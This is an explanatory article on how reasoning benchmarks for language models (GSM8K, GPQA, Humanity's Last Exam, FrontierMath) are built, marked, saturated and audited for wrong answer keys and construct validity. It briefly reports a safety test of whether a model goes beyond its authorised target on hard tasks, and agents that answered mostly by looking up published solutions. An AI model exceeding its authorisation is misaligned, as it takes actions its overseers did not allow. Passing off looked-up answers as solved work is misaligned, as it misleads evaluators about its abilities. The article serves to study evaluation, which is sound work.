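# Reasoning Benchmarks for Language Models: How They Are Built and What They Measure

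## What is a reasoning benchmark?

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a rule for marking answers, which researchers use to compare how well language models reason. The problems range from school arithmetic to questions that no mathematician has answered. AI companies publish their models' scores when they release them, and customers and policymakers rely on those scores to judge what the models can do.

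A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time computing which token is likely to come next from all the text so far. When the prompt is a question, the natural continuation is an answer. The model follows the same procedure whether it works the answer out or reproduces it from its training data, which is a large part of why reasoning is hard to test.

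Models get more multi-step problems right if they write out the steps before the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called such a series of steps a chain of thought. In their standard illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the solved example in the prompt gave only the answer, the model replied 27. When the example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The researchers also had the model print a row of dots instead of the steps, or write the steps after the answer. Neither helped much, so extra computing time alone probably does not explain the gain.

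In 2022, testers got models to write chains of thought by including solved examples in the prompt or adding the phrase "Let's think step by step". Since 2024, developers have trained what people call reasoning models to write long chains of thought unprompted, largely by rewarding correct final answers. Early examples include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gives a workable definition of reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion by linking intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Whether a model's chain of thought is reasoning in that sense is disputed. Wei and colleagues explicitly left the question open, and Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found no clear definition of reasoning in the literature on language models. A tester can set the dispute aside up to a point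 and count right answers, but what that count is evidence of is a separate question.

### Ability, task and metric

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and broke each into three parts: an ability the benchmark's makers claim to measure, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that turns responses into a score. Psychologists call such an ability a construct because nobody can observe it directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct and not about something else. Reasoning was the claimed ability in 18.5% of the benchmarks. Across all the benchmarks whose makers defined their construct, nearly half the definitions were contested.

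Bean and colleagues illustrate the scheme with GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the stored one after simple clean-up.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes how GSM8K was built. Contractors wrote about 8,500 problems, some based on suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. About 7,500 were for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Other contractors then solved every problem, and the team fixed or discarded those where the answers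 disagreed. In a further check on a subset, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. Cobbe and colleagues took this as the share that was broken or ambiguous, so a perfect solver would probably score a point or two below 100%.

Each problem in a benchmark is called an *item*, and the stored answers make up the *answer key*.

> A bakery fills 6 trays with 15 rolls each. It sells four fifths of the rolls before noon and gives 7 of the remaining rolls to a shelter. How many rolls are left?

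The answer in the key is 11. The tester puts the item into a prompt, usually after a few solved examples that all end with the same phrase. In the version used in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a project that ran many models through the same tests, one solved example ends "The answer is 72". The model tends to copy the phrase, so a short program called a parser can pick out the number after it. A good response would include the steps 6 × 15 = 90, 4/5 × 90 = 72, 90 − 72 = 18 and 18 − 7 = 11. The table shows how a simple parser that accepts only digits would treat that response and four others.

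| Model's response | Parsed answer | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct steps, then "The answer is 11." | 11 | 1 |
| Correct steps, then "The answer is 11 rolls." | 11 | 1 |
| Correct steps, then "The answer is eleven." | none | 0 |
| "90 − 72 = 19 and 19 − 7 = 11. The answer is 11." | 11 | 1 |
| "90 − 7 = 83. The answer is 83." | 83 | 0 |

The model's score is the share of items marked 1. The test set-up is everything around the model during a run: the prompt and its examples, any tools, the length limit, the number of attempts, and the controlling software.

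The third row is a correct solution that gets no credit. The fourth contains two slips that cancel out, and it gets full credit. Cobbe and colleagues warned about the latter case from the start. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led one 2022 model to correct GSM8K answers, and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence. That error is tolerable when the answer is a number that is hard to guess, but it would be far worse for yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right about half the time. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) object more fundamentally that mathematicians reject a correct result if the argument for it is faulty, so a metric that ignores the argument is a poor fit for mathematics. Exact match is easy to apply, though, and it is the most common method. Of the benchmarks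 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used it at least in part, while 17.1% used a judge model, which is a second language model that marks the first one's answers.

### The kinds of reasoning that benchmarks cover

Philosophers sort reasoning by how the conclusion relates to the evidence. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. For example, if all mammals have kidneys and all whales are mammals, then all whales have kidneys. Induction generalises from repeated observations, so its conclusions are only probable. Abduction picks the best explanation, as when a driver who finds a puddle under a car that will not start suspects a leaking radiator. Huang and Chang, who use these examples, note that much of the work on language models concerns informal deduction.

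Benchmark makers mostly sort by subject matter instead, but they disagree on the categories. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) has headings for code and spatial reasoning, while Leelawat and Griffin's *Watson & Holmes* (2026) has headings for commonsense and for questions that require combining several facts. Knowing five kinds is enough to follow most of the debate.

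Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, tests deductive reasoning by asking a model to write, check or repair formal proofs. The symbols have no particular meaning, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. A program finds the first real error in each proof.

**Mathematical reasoning.** GSM8K sits at the easy end. MATH, also from 2021, has 12,500 problems from American school competitions.

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge tests scientific reasoning with roughly 8,000 multiple-choice questions from school science. To answer them, a model has to recall facts and then apply them.

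One question in CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The options are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a pebble and a mountain.

**Abstract-pattern reasoning.** In ARC-AGI (unrelated to the AI2 challenge also shortened to ARC), the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The first two versions were static puzzles like this. The third, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the solver in small interactive environments without instructions. The foundation also tested people, which gives the benchmark a human baseline, meaning a score for a described group of humans on the same items under stated conditions. People could solve every environment, while the best AI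 systems scored under 1% in March 2026.

These kinds differ widely in how much knowledge they require, and a model can sometimes answer from knowledge instead of reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of asking a model whether two colours are enough to colour a network of points so that no linked points match. A model that has memorised the theorem about loops of odd length can answer as soon as it finds such a loop, so a right answer is weak evidence that it can reason. Conversely, a wrong answer on a school science item may be due to a missing fact rather than poor reasoning.

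All these benchmarks are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Safety evaluations test whether a model could or would cause harm and whether its safeguards hold. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports both kinds: mathematics scores, and a test of whether the model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible.

### Saturation and the move to harder problems

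A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more precisely as the point where the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, the paper calls it stagnation, which a better generation of models may end.

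The saturation index measures how close together the top models' scores are on a benchmark. It is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. On MATH-500, a 500-item subset of MATH, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The gap is 0.01 and its standard error is 0.034, so *R* is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated.

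That count deserves some caution because Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its number of items, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. With all 500 items in the ordinary formula, the index for MATH-500 drops to about 0.14, which they would class as low saturation. In their sensitivity check, using the full item count barely changes the ranking of benchmarks, but fewer than one in five stay in the same class. Even with the ordinary formula, the gap on MATH-500 is 1.4 standard errors, which is still too small to rank first above fifth with confidence.

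Arkoudas and Batzoglou instead think a benchmark becomes obsolete only when *most* models score above 90%. They see nothing wrong with two or three models scoring near the top if the test still separates the rest. The stricter standard seems right for choosing between the two best models, and theirs for surveying the whole field. Saturation isn't always bad, since on a valid test it means that models have mastered the task.

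Benchmarks of school mathematics were the first to be saturated. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model trained with their baseline method would need 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 80% on GSM8K, about 57,000 times as many as the largest model they had tested. Far smaller models passed 80% by 2023, and chains of thought accounted for much of the improvement. MATH was meant to be much harder, and the best result in its original paper was 6.9%. Test makers then turned to specialist questions, first with graduate-level science in GPQA in 2023, then with FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, both written by experts to be hard for the best models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had saturated both ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9%, and the top tier of FrontierMath. But in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize measured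 the same model at 62.7% with its standard controlling software, so whether a benchmark is saturated can depend on who runs it and how.

The latest step is to use problems that nobody has solved. These have no answer key, so they need a different metric. For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, the research group Epoch AI chose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a program to check, such as finding a polynomial with a particular property. *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that this approach leaves out most open problems, because they call for a proof of a general statement and so have no such object to check.

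The alternative is to require a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces an Epoch AI benchmark that requires such proofs for 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At launch, the best of five models solved two problems within a budget of $300 per problem. But the score also depends on skill at writing proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, its proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model could have the mathematical idea but exhaust its budget before finishing the Lean proof.

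One great advantage of unsolved problems is that their solutions cannot be in the training data. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in that data, is a constant concern with a set as old and public as GSM8K. The protection lasts only until someone publishes a solution. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) includes a test on 40 recently solved mathematics problems. No model agent rediscovered more than seven of the solutions without web access. When agents had access, they succeeded mostly by looking up the published solutions.

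## How are the questions written and checked?

Unless a problem is unsolved, someone has to work out its answer and store it when the question is written, and a benchmark's scores are only as good as its stored answers. These answers are fairly reliable for easy questions like those in GSM8K, where 1.7% of problems are doubtful. Fewer people can check harder questions, and when reviewers rechecked FrontierMath in 2026, they found errors in 42% of its problems.

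### Four sources of questions

Experts wrote most of the hard benchmarks of recent years from scratch. This lets the makers set the difficulty as high as they like, and a new question isn't yet on the web for a model to memorise. But the test covers whatever the recruited experts happen to know, and for some questions only a handful of people could spot a mistake in the answer key.

Taking questions from human exams and competitions, as MATH does, is cheaper. Thousands of candidates have already answered these questions. They tend to complain if the answer key is wrong, and their results can be compared with a model's. One drawback is that the questions and their solutions are widely available online. Another is that examiners leave out tasks every candidate can do, such as counting the mugs in a picture, which are still worth testing in a language model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis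 and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 prompts that people find easy. One asks how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and models from several companies got it wrong.

A template is a question with blanks that a program fills in. In the bakery problem, a fifth of the rolls are left at noon. If the numbers of trays, rolls per tray and rolls given away become variables *t*, *r* and *g*, the answer is *tr*/5 − *g*, and the program can compute it for every version. The values need some constraints, since 4 trays of 8 rolls would leave 6.4 rolls unsold. One template yields thousands of new questions, and all their answer keys are correct as long as the formula is correct.

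Questions made from one template lack variety. A thousand bakery items are all solved the same way, so they provide little more evidence about reasoning in general than one item does. They are better evidence about reliability. Kelly and colleagues built each of their starting questions into a family of four related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but the average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model succeeded on it consistently. The team picked starting questions on which a failure would be surprising, so these figures don't describe easy tasks as a whole, but the drop between them is still informative.

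Open research problems are the newest source of questions. They rule out memorised solutions, but the scale is coarse. Each of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős is worth about 1.5 percentage points, and a score of zero may mean either that the model is weak or that the problems are out of everyone's reach. Curators can also make an error similar to a wrong answer key by overlooking an old proof, so that the problem tests literature search instead of research.

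### Adversarial filtering

Models improve so quickly that an expert-written test can be close to saturation by the time it comes out. To guarantee that a test is hard for current models, many makers try each draft question on those models and keep only the ones the models get wrong. This method is called adversarial filtering, and OpenAI used it for IndQA, a benchmark on Indian languages and culture.

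The filter keeps any question where the model's answer differs from the key, whether the model or the key is wrong. Suppose experts draft 1,000 questions and get the key wrong for 50 of them. If current models solve 80% of the sound questions and match only one of the 50 wrong keys, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and 49 with wrong keys. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 20%.

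| | Sound key | Wrong key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts | 950 | 50 |
| Discarded because the models match the key | 760 | 1 |
| Kept | 190 | 49 |

Wrong keys made up 5% of the drafts, but they make up 20.5% of the finished benchmark (49 of 239). More generally, let *e* be the share of drafts with wrong keys and *a* the share of sound drafts that the models solve. If the models never match a wrong key, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

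*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

As *a* approaches 1, so does the fraction. If 5% of drafts have wrong keys and the models solve 95% of the sound ones, just over half of the surviving questions have wrong keys. So the same writers, working just as carefully, will produce a worse benchmark each time the models in the filter improve. Ambiguous questions survive for the same reason. The obvious remedy is for other experts to check the surviving questions, ideally by solving each one without seeing the key.

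Filtering can also make comparisons between models unfair. A model used in the filter has already failed nearly every item once, so a model that wasn't used may get some of those items right even if it is no better overall.

### GPQA

GPQA (graduate-level, Google-proof questions and answers), which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, used people to filter its questions. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. The question writers had PhDs in the subject or were working towards one. A second expert in the same field answered each draft and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Then three people with comparable training in other fields tried the question with unrestricted access to the web, spending more than half an hour on each question on average.

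The expert validators got 65% right and the skilled non-experts 34%. *All evaluations*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, still quotes these figures. Blind guessing would give 25%, so the web helped the non-experts surprisingly little. The gap between the two groups is good evidence that the answer keys are sound overall, because experts would have no advantage in matching keys that were mostly arbitrary.

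Still, the experts missed 35% of the questions. After reading the question writer's explanation, some recognised that they had made a clear mistake. Leaving those cases out raises their accuracy to 74%. The remaining quarter is a mixture of questions with doubtful answer keys and questions that were too hard for the validator, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which are which.

Rein and colleagues' payment scheme at least discouraged wrong answer keys. Question writers earned a bonus when the other experts agreed with their answer, as well as when the non-experts missed it. Rein and colleagues also selected a subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond, on which the experts agreed and the non-experts failed. Artificial Analysis lists the 65% expert accuracy and 34% non-expert accuracy beside this subset, but both figures describe the wider set. They shouldn't be used as a human baseline for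 Diamond, because selecting for agreement automatically raises the experts' accuracy.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers far more subjects than GPQA, but each question went through less checking. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built it together with the HLE Contributors Consortium. They describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). *Nature* published the paper in January 2026, a year after the benchmark first appeared.

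Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries wrote the 2,500 public questions. About 41% are mathematics, while humanities and social science together make up 9%. One question is how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires translating the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone. Roughly a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest have a short exact answer. To attract experts, the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question they accepted.

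Before submitting a question, the author had to try it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with an exact answer could pass only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. If a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the author to adjust the question, for instance by adding answer options.

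The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the model filter. This filter could have greatly increased the proportion of questions with errors. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of these passed, they would have made up about 16% of the 13,000. This is a rough illustration, since an author could make several attempts with the same question.

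Human reviewers with graduate degrees came next. In the first round, one to three of them commented on each question and helped the author improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers approved the questions they thought good enough, cutting about 6,000 candidates down to the public set and a private one. The organisers asked reviewers to judge whether a question followed the guidelines, but didn't expect them to verify the full solution. This is the weak point of the design, because the filter admitted wrong answer keys very easily and the reviewers were the only people who could have removed them afterwards.

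The makers knew about the limitation and, after the release, offered rewards to people who reported errors. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search and removed those that were easy to look up.

The models used in the filter initially scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). The makers acknowledge that these scores are low partly because of the filter, and above zero because models answer inconsistently across attempts. The filter seems to have had little effect on comparisons, at least for o1, since DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same period that wasn't in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions.

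### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is narrower and was designed for automatic checking. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, mathematicians wrote original problems that typically take a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and in the hardest cases days. Other mathematicians reviewed the problems for mistakes, ambiguities and answers that would be easy to guess. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. Epoch has published only twelve of the problems, which makes it harder for models to memorise the rest.

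A model may reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short Python function that returns its final answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. A program runs the function and compares the result with the correct answer. Typical answers are so large or complicated that a blind guess would almost never be right, unlike in GPQA.

The program checks only the final answer, so a model can skip a proof and still get credit if its answer is right. Jay Pantone, who wrote two problems that OpenAI models solved, accepted the solutions as valid but noticed that both took numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Another author thinks that models get his problem wrong because they make a plausible assumption and don't try to prove it.

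OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, before the 2026 correction OpenAI had all 290 non-public problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, plus 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch kept the rest to itself. No other AI company had such access, and it may have helped OpenAI's models.

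One test of whether OpenAI's access gave it an advantage is to compare scores on the two groups of problems. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions the company had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference is statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the held-out groups contain only 53 and 20 problems, so the test would probably miss anything but a large advantage. OpenAI also had the text of every problem in Tiers 1–3, so the comparison there could detect the use of leaked solutions but not a benefit from practising on the problems themselves.

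### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The first prominent outside check of HLE came in July 2025 from FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used one of its agents and independent experts to examine 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. FutureHouse judged that published evidence supported about half of the answer keys and directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7%. For about a fifth, the verdict depended on interpretation.

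One of its examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is predicted to be a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that published figures for Earth's noble gases leave it out. It also considered the question trivia rather than research. A question writer looking for something that every model gets wrong could easily end up with a question like this.

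The makers responded in their paper with their own estimates. Before the release, students from leading American universities had fully solved two samples of 200 questions, and the makers used the first to find and fix common faults. After the second, they estimated the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public set. With a sample of that size, chance could move the figure by about 5 percentage points either way. A new review of a subset in biology, chemistry and health found a rate of about 18%. The makers argue that FutureHouse's method inflated its figure. Their own 18% would have been 25% if a single dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question.

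There are good reasons to use several reviewers. In a few cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and that the others had missed. Some questions also draw on the question writer's own experiments, so a literature search may not confirm a correct answer. And some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, even if no source states it outright.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* states, however, that every answer is unambiguous and easy to verify. An answer that rests on unpublished laboratory experience, or that is only the best of the options, may well be correct, but it doesn't fit that description. FutureHouse's 29% probably overstates the share of wrong keys, but it may be a fair estimate of the share that an outsider can't rely on.

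In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba checked the whole benchmark, examining each item's question, answer and written solution separately. Experts reviewed each item, several models tried it eight times, and a second group of experts decided whether to accept it. They accepted 668 items unchanged. For faulty items that could be fixed, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs and another expert decided on the final version, which produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain uncertain.

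More than 668 of the 2,500 keys were right, because many of the revisions concern only the written solution, which does not affect a model's mark. The team often marked items "uncertain" because it lacked the expertise to decide. It attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so most doubtful items in the humanities could only be marked "uncertain". Where the answer itself was at fault, however, it was usually wrong rather than incomplete or badly formatted.

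Even then, the correct answer can depend on how one reads the question. One item concerns a technique for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. It asks what fraction of the drafted tokens the second model accepts if both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because hardware computes the two steps slightly differently, so the rounding differs. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. The original answer is defensible for real machines, but nobody could have known from the question whether it was about theory or practice.

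The table shows the percentage of text-only items that seven models answered correctly before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only the items whose question or answer changed.

| Model | HLE | HLE-Verified | Changed items, before | Changed items, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
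| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the overall gain as 7 to 10 points, though DeepSeek gained 11.5. The figures in the paper's text and table differ by up to a point in places, so the decimals aren't very reliable. The models' ranking didn't change.

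We can also use these numbers to estimate the share of items that were changed, though the paper doesn't give this estimate. If the whole gain came from the changed items, their share is the gain on the full set divided by the gain on those items. For GPT-5.2 that is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and for the other models it is between 24% and 29%. So about a quarter of the text-only items had a fault that the team thought serious enough to change the question or the answer key. This is well above the makers' 15.4%, although it includes formatting errors that may not have misled anyone.

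There are two reasons to be wary of the revised scores. Zhai and colleagues used models both to check answers and to suggest repairs, so some of the new answer keys may match models' answers because models helped write them. Part of the team also works on Qwen, one of the model families compared. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than most of the other models, so the results show no sign of favouritism.

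The revision also made models appear less overconfident. Models taking HLE must state their confidence in each answer, and calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and their actual accuracy. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Evidently, some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that had been marked wrong because of errors in the original answer key.

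### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath had seemed to have far fewer faulty problems. At release, its makers estimated that 7% were faulty because of a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer key or a bug in the checking program. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) repeats this estimate and says that, in October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. To be conservative, Epoch assumed an error rate of 10%.

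In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags looked valid. Epoch then had people review the set. The new version, released on 12 June, corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) were corrected or removed, more than four times the cautious assumption made eight months earlier.

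Epoch had been collecting errors as it came across them, so it couldn't tell how many were left. The original peer review had also missed most of them. Following a solution and finding it convincing is a weaker check than solving the problem afresh, but until recently, doing that for 350 research-level problems would have taken many days of specialists' time. Models can now do much of this work. When they were much weaker than the problem writers, an answer that differed from the key looked like another model error, but now it is a reason to check the key.

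Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version, while the ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

### What a wrong key does to a score

If 15 of a benchmark's 100 items have wrong answer keys, a perfect solver scores 85%, because its correct answers to those 15 are marked wrong. In general, correct answers can earn at most 1 − *w*, where *w* is the share of items with wrong keys.

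Wrong answer keys lower the scores of weaker models as well as stronger ones. If 15% of the keys are wrong, spread evenly over easy and hard questions, a model that can solve 90% of the questions scores 76.5%, and one that can solve 80% scores 68%. Fixing the keys raises both scores and widens the gap from 8.5 points to 10, but the order stays the same. Roughly this happened with both HLE and FrontierMath, so even a quite faulty benchmark may be good enough for ranking models. It's a poor basis for judging how much of a subject a model has mastered.

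A model can score above the cap only by giving wrong answers that match errors in the answer key, which suggests that it has seen the key or makes the same mistakes as the question writers.

Wrong answer keys may explain why some FrontierMath problems went unsolved in an October 2025 analysis. Epoch pooled well over a hundred runs of many models on Tiers 1–3 and counted every problem that any of them had ever solved. The total was 165 of 290, or 57%, and further runs were adding very little. Epoch also had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems another hundred times each, and it solved none of them. After allowing for 10% of problems being faulty, Epoch concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time.

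The 2026 review left 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged, close to the share that models had solved. The match may be partly coincidence, since Epoch hasn't said how far the solved and unchanged problems overlap. But when a tester only checks whether answers match the key, a problem with a wrong key looks the same as one that is too hard, however often the model tries it. Wrong keys very likely explain why models seemed unable to solve some of the problems.

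### Scores in late 2026

By August 2026, the highest HLE score Artificial Analysis had measured was Claude Fable 5's 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, but that model had tools, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The newer score may already be close to the highest score possible with the faulty items. If 15.4% of the items are faulty, as the makers estimate, a perfect solver would score about 85%. If a quarter are faulty, and a perfect solver matched the answer key on the same share of those as the models in Zhai and colleagues' test did, it would score in the high seventies.

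HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a smaller and more carefully checked set. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, two types that the original mixed together. Models get one attempt at each question, without tools. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in Artificial Analysis' own test, reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. Artificial Analysis now treats the original HLE and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests.

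FrontierMath Tier 4 has almost no room left for higher scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of it in October 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the corrected version by September 2026. Of the 43 problems in that version, 41 are private, so the score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems. This is also fairly strong evidence that the corrected answer keys are right, because a model is unlikely to match 40 such complicated answers by luck. The evidence would be stronger if AI had not helped correct the keys.

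## What would show that a score measures reasoning?

A correct answer key ensures that right answers earn marks, but it doesn't show what ability produced them. GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 shows that the model can find the answers to very hard problems. We need more evidence to claim that it is good at mathematical reasoning, or at reasoning in general, because a model could reach some of the same answers through recall or numerical shortcuts. Psychologists have faced this problem for decades when measuring intelligence and personality, and benchmark researchers have borrowed most of their vocabulary from psychology.

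### Six strands of construct validity

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, points out that a test's construct validity can be partial. There are several kinds of evidence for it, and a benchmark can do well on one and badly on another.

A test has *face validity* if it appears at first sight to measure what it is meant to measure. GSM8K has it because its word problems take several steps to solve, and most people would call that reasoning. Face validity is weak evidence that a score measures reasoning, since a memorised solution looks the same as one the model worked out.

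*Content validity* means that the tasks cover every important part of the construct. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on AIME problems therefore wouldn't predict how well it performs on problems with larger numbers.

*Predictive validity* is whether scores predict performance elsewhere or later. If a company picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its high reasoning score, models with higher scores should make fewer mistakes on tax forms. Agreement with an outside outcome like this is also called criterion validity.

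*Ecological validity* is whether the test resembles the setting people care about. GPQA questions come with four answers to choose from, but chemists at work rarely have a short list that is supposed to include the right answer.

*Convergent validity* means that tests of the same ability agree. GSM8K and MathQA both consist of math word problems, so a model that ranks high on one should rank high on the other. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that the two rankings differed until every model received the same preparation.

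A test has *discriminant validity* if its scores don't closely track abilities it isn't supposed to measure. The GSM8K paper acknowledges that some of the benchmark's difficulty comes from reading comprehension. If GSM8K scores tracked scores on reading tests as closely as scores on other mathematics tests, it would be hard to tell whether they measured mathematical ability or reading comprehension.

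### Three accounts of what establishes validity

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts from the philosophy of psychology of what these checks are meant to establish.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour. They called the web of expected relations a nomological network. Good reasoning, for instance, should correlate with good working memory and with success at tasks such as continuing a sequence. A reasoning test is valid if its scores show these expected relations.

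Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane looked instead at how people interpret and use a score. The tester has to state each step in the argument from the score to its use and support it with evidence. In the tax example, the steps might be that the marking is accurate, the test items represent a wider set of problems, the skill carries over to tax forms, and the harm from the remaining mistakes is acceptable.

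In 2004, Denny Borsboom proposed a stricter standard, under which a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature is real and a rise in temperature makes the liquid expand.

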